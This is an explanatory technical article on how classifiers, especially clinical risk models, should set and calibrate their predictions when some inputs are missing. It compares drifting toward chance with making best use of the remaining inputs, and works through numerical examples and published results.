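# Should a predictor become indecisive when its inputs go missing?

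## Missing inputs, confidence and calibration

Predictive models often have to make predictions when some of their usual inputs are missing. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to estimate the probability of a disease from a blood test and a scan, and the network learned from past patients who had both. A new patient has a positive blood test, but the scanner is out of order and the doctor needs an estimate now. The blood result is an observed input, meaning the model still receives it for this patient, and the scan is a missing input. What probability should the network give?

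One common answer is that the prediction should move toward chance. In *PROMISSING*, Kia, Mohammadian Rad and colleagues (2022) predicted which patients with psychotic disorders would be in remission after four weeks on an antipsychotic drug. They took 17 patients with complete records and deleted whole groups of measurements, one group after another. A network trained on records with missing values filled in kept responding to the remaining measurements, while the predictions of networks built with their own method moved toward a probability of 0.5. Kia and colleagues consider this a safety feature, because a definite prediction about an unmeasured patient could do serious harm.

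The other answer is that the model should make the most of the inputs it still has. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed regions from photographs to see how image classifiers responded. They hoped for a "best-effort" prediction from the features that remained. In the hospital case, the positive blood test is still evidence when the scanner is broken, so the model should still use it.

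A prediction close to chance is *indecisive*, and a prediction that still changes with the observed inputs is *reactive*. A prediction can be both if it changes with the blood test but stays close to chance. We judge both kinds against the reference prediction, which is the true probability of the outcome given only the observed inputs and is derived in the next section.

Clinical models often have to make predictions with inputs missing. STRATIFY helps emergency doctors decide which patients with acute heart failure can safely go home. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, report that for more than 30% of such patients, the value of at least one of its 13 risk factors was unavailable when the doctor had to decide. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a model whose software calculated the risk during anaesthesia,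 too late for the physician to supply missing values. Systems with several sensors also lose inputs when something blocks a camera or a laser scanner fails, and language models may receive an incomplete patient file. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), a test of clinical judgement, found that models often reached a verdict that the file could not support, and sometimes declined to give one that it could.

### What a network gets in place of a missing input

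A neuron in the first layer of an ordinary network computes a weighted sum of all the inputs:

$$a = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_i$ is the weight the network learned for that input, and $b$ is a learned constant. The sum needs a number for every input. Databases usually mark a missing value as NaN ("not a number"), and a single NaN makes the whole sum NaN. Someone therefore has to choose a *fill value* to replace it, such as zero, the average over past patients, or, for an image, a grey or black patch.

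The network then multiplies the fill value by the same weight as a real measurement. If blood pressure is missing and the fill value is zero, the network treats the patient as having a blood pressure of zero. An average is a more plausible fill value, but it hides the fact that the measurement is missing. If two patients' other results agree, the network gives the same probability to one whose scan came out exactly average and one who never had a scan, because it receives the same numbers for both. Yet the doctor knows much less about the second patient. In *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, Austin, White and colleagues (2021) similarly criticize statistical analyses that fill each gap once for treating the guess as if it were known with certainty.

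Filling gaps with zeros has another side effect. *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* (2019) shows that a network's expected output can depend on how many zeros the input contains. Two similar patients can then get different predictions because one record has more gaps. More gaps may well justify some change in the prediction, but this change comes from the arithmetic of the weights and isn't particularly related to how much information is missing.

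The effect is easiest to see in images. When Jain and colleagues blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, a standard convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the picture) labelled the result a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they had removed. They call this *missingness bias*, a systematic drift toward certain classes caused by the fill value (here, black) rather than by the loss of information.

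Some models can accept missing inputs. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, called tokens, so an engineer can leave out the tokens for a missing region. XGBoost, a widely used method built on decision trees, accepts missing values (NaN) directly. But *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) found that XGBoost's built-in handling of gaps could make missingness bias worse, as it did on two medical datasets. According to Sun and colleagues, clinical practice has adopted only naive ways of filling gaps, such as using the mean, because computing resources and technical capacity are limited. *Missing data and prediction* notes in a table that the mean "only works for the average individual".

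### Confidence, entropy and two meanings of "chance"

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or *logit*, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three possible diagnoses and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's *confidence* is the probability of its top answer, here 0.67. Its *entropy* measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

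$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

That gives 1.20 bits in the example. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. With three answers, its maximum is 1.58 bits, reached when each has a probability of one third.

Softmax probabilities add up to one whatever the inputs. An ordinary classifier has no separate output for "insufficient information", so any caution about missing inputs has to show up in the probabilities. When it doesn't, the result can be a *confident error*, a wrong answer given with high confidence. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) describes one way to measure such errors, the E99, which is the error rate among predictions to which the model assigns 99% confidence. If those confidences were accurate, the E99 would be about 1%.

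"Chance" can mean the *uniform prediction*, which gives every answer the same probability, or the *base rate*, the frequency of each outcome when nothing about the case is known. The two are the same only when the outcomes are equally common. In the data that Kia and colleagues used, 67% of patients went into remission, but before training the researchers resampled the smaller class until the two classes were the same size. Their networks' drift to 0.5 therefore matches both the uniform prediction and the base rate of the balanced training set, and the experiment does not show which of the two the networks approach. For a patient with no data, 0.5 is too low by 17 percentage points, because the base rate among the actual patients is 67%.

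The two meanings differ far more when the disease is rare. Suppose 1% of people have the disease, and the model uses a blood test to estimate one patient's risk at 30%. Its top answer is "healthy", with 70% confidence and an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the blood result then goes missing and the model falls back to the base rate, confidence in "healthy" rises to 99% and entropy drops to 0.08 bits. So a model can become indecisive in the base-rate sense while becoming more confident. Asking for lower confidence whenever an input disappears amounts to asking for the uniform prediction, perhaps unintentionally.

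### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities agree with frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

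$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

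$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is their accuracy and $\text{conf}$ their average confidence.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were typically overconfident, and some current ones still are. *MUSE* (2026), a network for millimetre-wave radio sensing, was overconfident on all its datasets until its developers applied temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number fitted on held-out data. The scaling cut the ECE by 45 to 70% across four datasets. But Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out cases and the later test cases come from the same distribution, so a number fitted on complete records is not guaranteed to work for records with gaps.

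ECE can also hide overconfidence on incomplete records. Suppose a model makes 200 predictions, all with 80% confidence, half of them for patients with complete records. It gets 90 of the 100 complete cases right and 70 of the 100 incomplete ones, so it is right 160 times in 200 and its ECE is zero. Yet it is overconfident by 10 points on incomplete records and underconfident by 10 points on complete ones. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) explains more generally that ordinary calibration averages over all inputs with the same confidence, however different they are. Computing the ECE separately for incomplete cases would reveal the problem, but researchers have seldom done this. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, reviewed methods for coping with a lost sensor or scan and found that none of the works measured whether confidence stayed calibrated.

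The second measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the predicted probability and what happened. For a yes-or-no outcome, Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, write it as

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( f(x_i) - y_i \bigr)^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the predicted probability for case $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Sinaga and Nair gloss a score of 0 as perfect calibration, but it takes more than that: every prediction has to be 0 or 1, and correct.

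The difference between the two measures matters for the hospital case. In an invented group of 100 patients who have had the blood test but no scan, 50 tested positive, and 25 of those have the disease. The other 50 tested negative, and 5 of those have it, so the base rate is 30%.

| How the model treats patients without a scan | Probability of disease after a positive / negative blood test | ECE | Brier score |
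|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prediction | 50% / 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Base rate | 30% / 30% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uses the blood test, at its true worth | 50% / 10% | 0 | 0.17 |
| Uses the blood test, overconfidently | 95% / 10% | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The base-rate model is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another. Only the Brier score distinguishes it from the model that uses the blood test properly. The last row shows the case that worries Kia and colleagues, in which a model reacts too strongly to the remaining input and does worse on both measures than one that answers 50% every time.

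Most classifiers train on a third measure, *cross-entropy* or log loss, which averages $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the true answer. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that, in expectation, this loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities. That expectation is taken only over the cases the loss covers, so if every training case had a scan, the loss does not directly constrain what the network does without one.

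### Why the input is missing

Why an input is missing can matter as much as the fact that it is missing. The usual classification, which goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, has three *missingness mechanisms*. Let $m$ indicate which inputs are missing, $x_{obs}$ be the observed values and $x_{mis}$ be the unobserved values.

- **Missing completely at random:** the pattern of gaps has nothing to do with the patient, so $P(m \mid x_{obs}, x_{mis}) = P(m)$. Austin and colleagues give the example of a sample that the laboratory lost or damaged.
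- **Missing at random:** the pattern may depend on observed values but, given those, not on the unseen ones, so $P(m \mid x_{obs}, x_{mis}) = P(m \mid x_{obs})$. Doctors might order a test less often for older patients, with every patient's age on record and nothing else affecting the choice.
- **Missing not at random:** the pattern depends on the unseen value even after allowing for everything observed. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random*, point to body mass index, which a doctor is more likely to record for a patient who looks overweight.

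The term "missing at random" misleads many people, because data that fit it can be far from random. Bhaskaran and Smeeth simulated patients whose blood pressure was missing 80% of the time if they were young and free of heart disease, but 10% of the time if they were elderly and had it. The missing pressures were lower on average than the recorded ones. But among patients of the same age and heart-disease status, missing and recorded pressures had the same distribution, which is all the definition requires. Nobody can check this condition from the data alone, because doing so would require the missing values. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* adds that clinical values are rarely missing completely at random.

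Rubin designed his scheme for drawing inferences from a dataset, and it fits prediction imperfectly. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) points out that the scheme's definitions do not distinguish training data from test data, or the outcome from the inputs. A predictor needs both distinctions. If doctors skip the scan for patients who look well, a missing scan is itself a sign of health (*informative missingness*), and a model that falls back on the base rate will overstate their risk. If the new hospital skips scans for some other reason, a missing scan no longer means what it did in training, a problem known as *missingness shift*.

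### Missing, noisy and unfamiliar inputs

A noisy input, such as a blurred scan, still carries some information about the patient, while a scan that was never taken provides at most what can be inferred from why it is missing. Moayedikia also distinguishes the complete loss of an input stream from noise and from a change in the data.

Inputs can also be complete but unlike the training data, as when a network trained on adults receives a child's scan. Dymond calls the resulting uncertainty *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from gaps in the training data, as opposed to *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. More training cases can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but finding out what a patient's missing scan would have shown requires doing the scan.

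In practice, a fill value can turn a missing input into an unfamiliar one. If a tenth of the training patients had no scan and the same fill value stood in for it, the network has at least been trained on that pattern. But when a network trained only on complete photographs receives one with black squares, the image is unfamiliar as well as incomplete, and either problem could cause a wrong answer. Jain and colleagues could separate the two for the flatworm by dropping the same regions from a vision transformer's input without putting black squares in their place. The transformer either kept its original answer or gave a reasonable one for what was left, such as "sea slug".

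## What the right prediction is when inputs are missing

In a simple example, 10% of patients have a disease, and there are two tests for it. Test A gives the right result for 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). For test B, both figures are 80%. Among people with the same disease status, the two tests err independently.

Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and 72 of these test positive twice (100 × 0.9 × 0.8). So do 18 of the 900 healthy patients (900 × 0.1 × 0.2). Two positive results therefore put a patient in a group of 90 people, 72 of whom are ill, and the probability of disease is 0.80. The same counting gives the other combinations:

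| Test A | Test B | Patients per 1,000 | Of whom ill | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 90 | 72 | 0.80 |
| positive | negative | 90 | 18 | 0.20 |
| negative | positive | 170 | 8 | 0.05 |
| negative | negative | 650 | 2 | 0.003 |

Suppose a patient tests positive on A and the laboratory loses the sample for B. Of the 180 patients with a positive A, 90 are ill, so the right probability is 0.50. Averaging the full-input predictions in the table gives the same number, because half of these patients would have tested positive on B, where the right prediction is 0.80, and half would have tested negative, where it is 0.20. If the laboratory also loses the sample for A, the right prediction is the average over all four rows, weighted by group size. This is 0.10, the base rate.

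### Averaging over the missing values

The same reasoning works for any outcome $y$ and any set of inputs:

$$P(y \mid x_{obs}) = \int P(y, x_{mis} \mid x_{obs})\, dx_{mis} = \int P(y \mid x_{obs}, x_{mis})\; p(x_{mis} \mid x_{obs})\, dx_{mis}$$

The left-hand side is the reference prediction. The first step sums over every value the missing inputs could have had, and the second applies the definition of conditional probability. So the reference prediction is the average of the full-input predictions over those values, weighted by each value's probability given the observed inputs.

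The weights are easy to get wrong. Of all patients, 26% test positive on B, but 50% of those with a positive A do, because a positive A makes the disease more likely and the disease makes a positive B more likely. Using the overall frequencies would give 0.26 × 0.80 + 0.74 × 0.20, or about 0.36, instead of the correct 0.50.

*Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision* (Ahmad and Tresp, 1993) worked out this rule for neural networks. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) proved that a predictor that is optimal on complete inputs stays optimal on incomplete ones if its user averages its outputs this way. The proof assumes that the pattern of gaps depends only on inputs that are always present, and that the random part of the outcome is independent of the gaps. When absence is informative, the rule needs a correction,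 described below.

### Why a single fill value goes wrong

Ahmad and Tresp illustrate the problem with a network that sorts cases into six classes using two features. In a new case, the only available feature rules out classes 4, 5 and 6. Nothing is known about the other feature, so classes 1, 2 and 3 should each get a probability of one third. The missing feature's mean happens to fall in the region of class 2, so a network given that mean assigns class 2 a probability close to 1 and will be wrong two times in three. Filling in any other single value would not help, because it would also fall in the region of some class. If past cases cluster in the region of class 1, class 1 should get the highest probability.

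They then tested this on seven hand gestures, using the positions of five fingertips (ten numbers) as inputs. They scored each network by how often the right gesture was among its top two answers. A network of Gaussian units did best. Each unit responds to inputs near a learned centre, so together the units also record where the training cases lie. With half the inputs missing, this network still scored 90% by averaging over the possible values of the missing inputs. An ordinary network also averaged over these values but did worse, because it treated them all as equally likely. On complete inputs, the ordinary network had done better, classifying 93.3% of the test cases correctly compared with 91.4% for the Gaussian network.

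Exact averaging often takes too much computation. In *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) proved that it is NP-hard (no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows) even for logistic regression combined with a simple model of the inputs. But approximations can do well. In *Efficient Methods for Dealing with Missing Data in Supervised Learning*, Tresp, Neuneier and Ahmad took the ten training cases closest to the new case on its observed inputs. They copied the missing values from each in turn, ran an ordinary network on all ten versions, and averaged the outputs, giving closer matches more weight. With five of the ten gesture inputs missing, the top-two score stayed above 90%, compared with below 60% when the missing values were filled in with the mean.

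According to Tresp, Ahmad and Neuneier, in *Training Neural Networks with Deficient Data*, replacing a missing input with its mean gives the right answer only when the function is linear and the missing input is independent of the others. Otherwise, using the mean can harm training too. They trained a network to predict house prices from 28 complete records and 225 records with one of two inputs missing. Filling the gaps with the mean gave worse predictions than discarding the 225 incomplete records. The network's output at the mean may be far from the actual price, so training makes a large correction based on an input value the house probably didn't have.

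Filling in the mean can also make a classifier systematically overconfident. Khosravi and colleagues show that if a logistic model favours "ill" whatever the missing value is, filling in the mean always overstates the probability of "ill". This happens because the curve that turns a score into a probability flattens out near 1, so a missing value that raises the score adds less probability than one that lowers it by the same amount removes.

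How large the overstatement is can be worked out for a close relative of logistic regression, the probit model, in which the probability is $\Phi(\text{score})$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Muller, Scornet and Josse (2025), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution within each pattern of gaps and prove that

$$P(y = 1 \mid x_{obs}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{1 + v}}\right)$$

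Here $s$ is the expected score given the observed inputs, and $v$ is the variance that the missing inputs contribute to the score. Filling in each missing input with its expected value gives the right $s$ but leaves out $v$. If $s$ is 2 and $v$ is 3, the filled-in model predicts $\Phi(2)$, or 98%, when the right prediction is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. For logistic regression, replacing $v$ by $\pi v / 8$ gives an answer within about 0.04 of the truth. The same problem occurs outside classification. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) analyzes an outcome that depends on the square of a weighted sum of the inputs, where filling in expected values also leaves out a variance term.

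### Losing an input can make a correct prediction more decisive

A correction for missing inputs often lowers confidence relative to a filled-in guess, but the right prediction can also become more confident when an input disappears. This happened with the rare disease and the lost blood result, and it can happen even when another test result remains. A patient who is positive on A and negative on B has a 0.20 probability of disease. If the result of A goes missing, the probability falls to about 0.03, because 20 of the 740 patients with a negative B are ill. Confidence in "healthy" rises from 80% to 97%, and the entropy drops from 0.72 to 0.18 bits. This increase in confidence is correct because the positive A was the only reason to worry about this patient, and the model no longer has it.

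For a patient who is positive on both tests, entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit when B is lost (probability 0.50), then falls to 0.47 bits when A is lost too (probability 0.10). A perfect predictor would therefore fail any check that required its entropy to rise each time an input is lost.

This example, with two tests and an ordinary disease, shows that uncertainty does not always scale with missing information for a single patient. The contrary view is natural and widespread. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) has the subtitle "Uncertainty Should Scale with Missing Information", which is close to a theorem as a statement about averages.

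### What does hold on average

Two results follow from the averaging rule. Write $p$ for the full-input prediction, which varies with the missing values, and $q$ for the reference prediction without them. The rule states that

$$q = E[\,p \mid x_{obs}\,]$$

Among patients who share the same observed inputs, removing an input therefore changes individual predictions but not their mean. Of the 740 patients with a negative B, 90 are positive on A and have a full-input prediction of 0.20. The other 650 are negative on both tests and have a prediction of 0.003. If A goes missing for all 740, each gets a prediction of 0.027, or 20 in 740. The prediction falls for the 90 and rises for the 650, but the average stays the same. If deleting inputs at random shifts a model's average prediction, the model is making a mistake, and missingness bias is one example.

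The other result concerns entropy. As a function of the probability, entropy is concave, meaning that its graph curves downward like an arch. For such a function the value at an average is at least the average of the values (Jensen's inequality), and so

$$H(q) = H\big(E[\,p \mid x_{obs}\,]\big) \;\ge\; E\big[\,H(p) \mid x_{obs}\,\big]$$

For the patients with a negative B, the left side (entropy without A) is 0.18 bits and the right side (average entropy with A) is 0.11. Losing A raises entropy from 0.03 to 0.18 bits for 650 of these patients, which outweighs the drop from 0.72 to 0.18 for the other 90. Averaging both sides over all patients shows that expected entropy cannot fall when an input is removed. In the example, it is 0.20 bits with both tests, 0.26 with A alone, 0.36 with B alone and 0.47 with neither. The differences measure how informative each test is. Losing B raises expected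 entropy by 0.06 bits if A is still available, and losing A raises it by 0.17 bits if B is.

The expected Brier score of the reference prediction behaves the same way, because $p(1-p)$ is concave too. It rises from 0.038 with both tests to 0.055 with A alone and 0.090 with neither. Average confidence cannot rise when a test is missing, but it can stay the same. It is 95% with both tests and 90% with A alone or with no tests. A positive A alone only raises the probability of illness to 0.50, so it never makes "ill" the more likely answer, and a doctor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that A was useless.

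The entropy result is an average over everything the evidence might have shown, so a particular piece of evidence can easily leave people less sure. Some people misapply the result to single cases. *George and the NIE* (2007) reports an argument of this kind about a US intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. Suppose the probability of an active programme was above one half before the estimate appeared. Since evidence supposedly cannot increase entropy, the estimate cannot have moved the probability back toward one half, so it must have raised it. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) recounts how the statistician Dennis Lindley distinguished the information in one result, which can be negative, from the average information of an experiment.

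Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, give "more missing, more uncertain" a precise form for numerical outcomes. They compare two patterns of gaps only when one contains the other. A patient without a scan is comparable with a patient who has neither scan nor blood test, but not with one who has the scan and lacks the blood test. Their main measure is the variance of the outcome given the observed inputs. On average it is at least as large under the bigger pattern, provided that two assumptions hold:

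- the inputs are missing completely at random;
- once all the inputs are known, the pattern of gaps gives no further information about the outcome.

They need these assumptions because they compare people who have one set of gaps with different people who have another, whereas the entropy inequality above compares the same patients before and after a deletion. In a real clinic the two comparisons can give different results. If doctors skip both tests for people who look well, and 2% of those people are ill, the untested patients have an entropy of 0.14 bits, less than the 0.20 bits expected for patients with both results.

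Zaffran and colleagues also show that losing an input increases uncertainty on average but not in every case. In their counterexample the outcome is $Y = X(2 + \xi)$, where $\xi$ is random noise with variance 1, so larger inputs bring more noise. With their input variance of 1.5, the outcome has a variance of 7.5 when $X$ is missing. When $X$ is observed, the variance is $X^2$, which averages 1.5 but is 9 when $X = 3$, so a case with $X = 3$ has less uncertainty when its only input is missing. In a linear model with normally distributed inputs missing completely at random, losing an input never reduces uncertainty, because the uncertainty depends only on which inputs are missing, not on the values of the others.

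### Falling back to chance or making the most of what is left

Kia and colleagues want predictions to drift toward chance as inputs go missing, while Jain and colleagues hope for the predictor's best effort. The results so far support Kia and colleagues about the endpoint, if "chance" means the base rate. When every input is missing and their absence is uninformative, the averaging rule returns the base rate. For the disease in the example, that is 10%, far from the uniform 50%.

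When all inputs are missing, the right prediction is the average outcome, which generally differs from the model's output for average inputs. Josse and colleagues give an example with one input that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, where the expected outcome is the square of that input. When the input is missing, the best prediction is 1/3, but a model given the mean input, 0.5, predicts 1/4.

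The right prediction also doesn't have to move steadily toward the base rate as inputs go missing. For the patient with a positive A and a negative B, it starts at 0.20. Losing B moves it away from the base rate, to 0.50, and then losing A as well brings it down to the base rate of 0.10. When every input is missing, the probit formula gives exactly the base rate. Its division by $\sqrt{1+v}$ pulls predictions toward 50% only relative to those of a model with its gaps filled in. That pull may be one reason a uniform fallback seems plausible.

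When only some inputs are missing, the case for staying reactive depends on how much the remaining inputs reveal about the missing ones. If two inputs are identical, losing one should not change the prediction. In Ahmad and Tresp's gesture example, if the thumb is hidden and the other four fingers are extended, the gesture could be "four" or "five", and every other gesture should get a probability of zero. If the little finger is hidden instead and the thumb and other fingers are extended, the answer is still "five". Tresp and colleagues point out that a factory may not need to stop production when a sensor fails if the other sensors implicitly contain the same information.

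Sometimes the model should react *more* strongly to an input after it has lost another. For linear models, *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) derives how the weight of a lost input passes to the observed inputs that correlate with it. Muller and colleagues have the same transfer in their probit formula, alongside the division that weakens the whole score. Take two inputs with variance 1, each with a weight of 1, and a correlation of $\rho$ between them. When one goes missing, the effective weight of the other becomes

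$$\frac{1 + \rho}{\sqrt{2 - \rho^2}}$$

If the inputs are uncorrelated, the model should multiply its response to the remaining input by 0.71, a reduction of about 30%. If their correlation is 0.8, it should multiply that response by 1.54, an increase of about 50%. A rule that reduces every response by a fixed amount per missing input would be wrong in both cases, and in the second it would reduce a response that should increase.

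When missingness is informative, the reference prediction also depends on which inputs are missing. It becomes $P(y \mid x_{obs}, m)$, where $m$ is the pattern of missing inputs. In the clinic that skips tests for people who look well, this is 2% for a patient without any test results. Josse and colleagues give an extreme example where the outcome on average equals the input when the input is observed, and three times the input when it is missing. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right prediction for a missing input is 1.5. A model trained on the observed cases predicts 0.5 when the missing input is replaced with the mean. No choice of fill values corrects this unless the model also receives an indicator that the input is missing.

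The harm that Kia and colleagues fear from a definite prediction comes from the action that follows it. Suppose that leaving an ill patient untreated is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy one. If the probability of disease is $p$, treatment has an expected harm of $1 - p$ and waiting has an expected harm of $19p$, so the doctor should treat whenever $p$ is above 5%. She should treat the patient with no results (10%) and can leave the one whose only result is a negative B (3%). The threshold is 5% rather than 50% because it already accounts for the unequal harms. If the model also shifted its probabilities to be safe, the doctor would unknowingly count those harms twice. Muller and colleagues likewise separate the probability from the yes-or-no decision, and note that the probability is more informative in medical diagnosis.

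### When the reference prediction cannot be trusted

All of this assumes that someone can calculate the reference prediction, at least approximately. Often nobody can, and the best argument for extra caution starts from that fact.

A classifier trained on complete inputs does not contain enough information to make the right prediction when some inputs are missing. Khosravi and colleagues show this with a logistic regression on two yes-or-no features that predicts correctly for every combination of features in two different populations. The positive class makes up 50% of one population and 36% of the other, so when both features are missing, the right predictions are 50% and 36%. The user cannot work out which applies by examining the classifier, because it is the same for both populations. The user also needs $p(x_{mis} \mid x_{obs})$, the distribution of the missing inputs given the observed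 ones, which has to come from input data gathered in a population like the one where the model is used.

Such data quickly become scarce when there are many patterns of gaps. A risk score with 13 inputs, like the one for acute heart failure, has 8,192 possible patterns, and most hospitals will have seen only a few of them often. Zaffran and colleagues study methods that return a set of possible answers and guarantee, without assumptions about the data, that the set contains the truth 90% of the time for every pattern. They prove that these sets must be uninformative for rare patterns. If a pattern has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the training set has 10,000 cases, any given answer, however implausible, must appear in the set for that pattern at least 89% of the time. A useful guarantee for rare patterns requires assuming both that inputs are missing completely at random and that, given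 the inputs, the gaps carry no information about the outcome, and a hospital may have no grounds for either assumption.

A Bayesian would treat ignorance about the population as one more missing input, assign probabilities to the possible populations, and average over them as well. The result is again a single best prediction, which needs no separate adjustment for caution. This works if the probabilities have a sound basis, but if they are guesses, it can make sense to protect against the worst case instead.

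Suppose the only result is from test B, and the doctor knows just that the base rate in her clinic is somewhere between 5% and 30%. After a positive B, the true probability of disease $q$ then lies between about 17% and 63%, and after a negative B between about 1% and 10%. If the model answers $r$, its expected log loss is

$$-q \log_2 r - (1 - q) \log_2 (1 - r)$$

For a fixed $r$, the expected loss is a straight line in $q$, so the worst case is at one end of the range. After a positive B, the safest answer is 50%, because its expected loss is 1 bit whatever $q$ is, while any other answer has an expected loss above 1 bit if $q$ is 50%. After a negative B, the safest answer is 10%, the top of the range. The expected loss of that answer rises with $q$, so its worst case is $q$ = 10%, and no other answer has a lower expected loss at that value.

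In this version, a cautious predictor chooses the value nearest to 50% that is compatible with the evidence. Its predictions are less decisive than they would otherwise be, but they still depend on the result of test B. If the fears turn out to be unfounded and the base rate is actually 10%, the right answers would have been 31% and 3%, and the cautious ones add only 0.07 bits of loss per patient, compared with 0.64 for a model that answers 50% to everyone.

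## What trained networks do as their inputs are removed

An ordinary network does not average over the missing values. It computes its answer from the fill value, and the two tests from the last section show how much the choice of that value can matter. Suppose the hospital enters a positive result as +1 and a negative one as −1. A network with no hidden layers can then reproduce all four of the full-input probabilities exactly, using the logit

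$$z = -2.20 + 2.20\,A + 1.39\,B$$

and the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a patient with a positive A, the first two terms cancel and only $1.39\,B$ remains. If B is missing, everything depends on the number that replaces it:

| Fill value for B | Logit | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0, midway between the two results | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.48, the mean over all patients | −0.67 | 0.34 |
| −1, the code for a negative result | −1.39 | 0.20 |
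| −9, a code some databases use for "missing" | −12.5 | 0.000004 |

The right answer is 0.50. A fill value of 0 gives that answer here for two reasons. Each test is equally reliable for ill and healthy people, so 0 counts as no evidence either way, and the two tests err independently. If A is also missing, filling both inputs with 0 leaves only the constant term of −2.20, which gives the base rate of 10%. The other fill values give wrong answers from the same weights. With −9, the network is almost certain that a patient with an even chance of disease is healthy.

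When researchers remove or corrupt a deep network's inputs, its predictions may likewise move toward a constant, stay confident, or shift toward classes that resemble the fill value. Most of the basic experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used the networks of that time, so their findings may not apply to newer networks unless later work has confirmed them.

### Reversion to a constant

The common view used to be that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are often confidently wrong. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to approach one fixed value, which was close to the *optimal constant solution*. This is the single output that minimizes the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ when the input is ignored:

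$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, $f^*$ is the base rate in the training data. For a network trained on squared error, it is the average outcome. For a network that outputs both a mean and a variance for a numerical outcome, it is the overall mean and variance.

The experiments covered eight datasets, including photographs, faces, skin lesions and product reviews, and all three of these losses. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The out-of-distribution score is the average probability this classifier gave to the correct source. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier can always separate them. On test sets with higher scores, the network's predictions were closer to the optimal constant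 solution. The text result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers kept only misclassified reviews to enlarge the shift, and classifiers tend to be less confident on cases they get wrong.

The classes are equally common in several of these datasets, so a drift toward the base rate is also a drift toward the uniform prediction, as it was for Kia and colleagues. A network whose outputs all shrank to zero would produce the same result. But shrinking outputs do not explain the results for networks that predict a variance, because their predicted variance rose toward the overall variance as Kang and colleagues rotated the images or added noise.

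Kang and colleagues propose an explanation based on how individual layers process their inputs. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix, adds constants called biases, and passes on the result. After training, the weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions. Features from familiar inputs lie mostly along these directions, but those from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so less of their signal gets through. If five layers in a row each passed on 60% of the usual signal, about 8% would be left at the end, and the biases would largely determine the output. To check this, Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero and found that the remaining output was close to the optimal constant solution.

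They also proved a version of this for simplified networks with two classes, labelled −1 and +1. In these networks, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training cases closest to the decision boundary. It therefore matches the base rate only if those borderline cases have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. That seems doubtful for a rare disease, where ill patients make up 1% of the training set but probably a much larger share of the borderline cases. So the proof gives the least support in cases like this, where the base rate is furthest from the uniform prediction.

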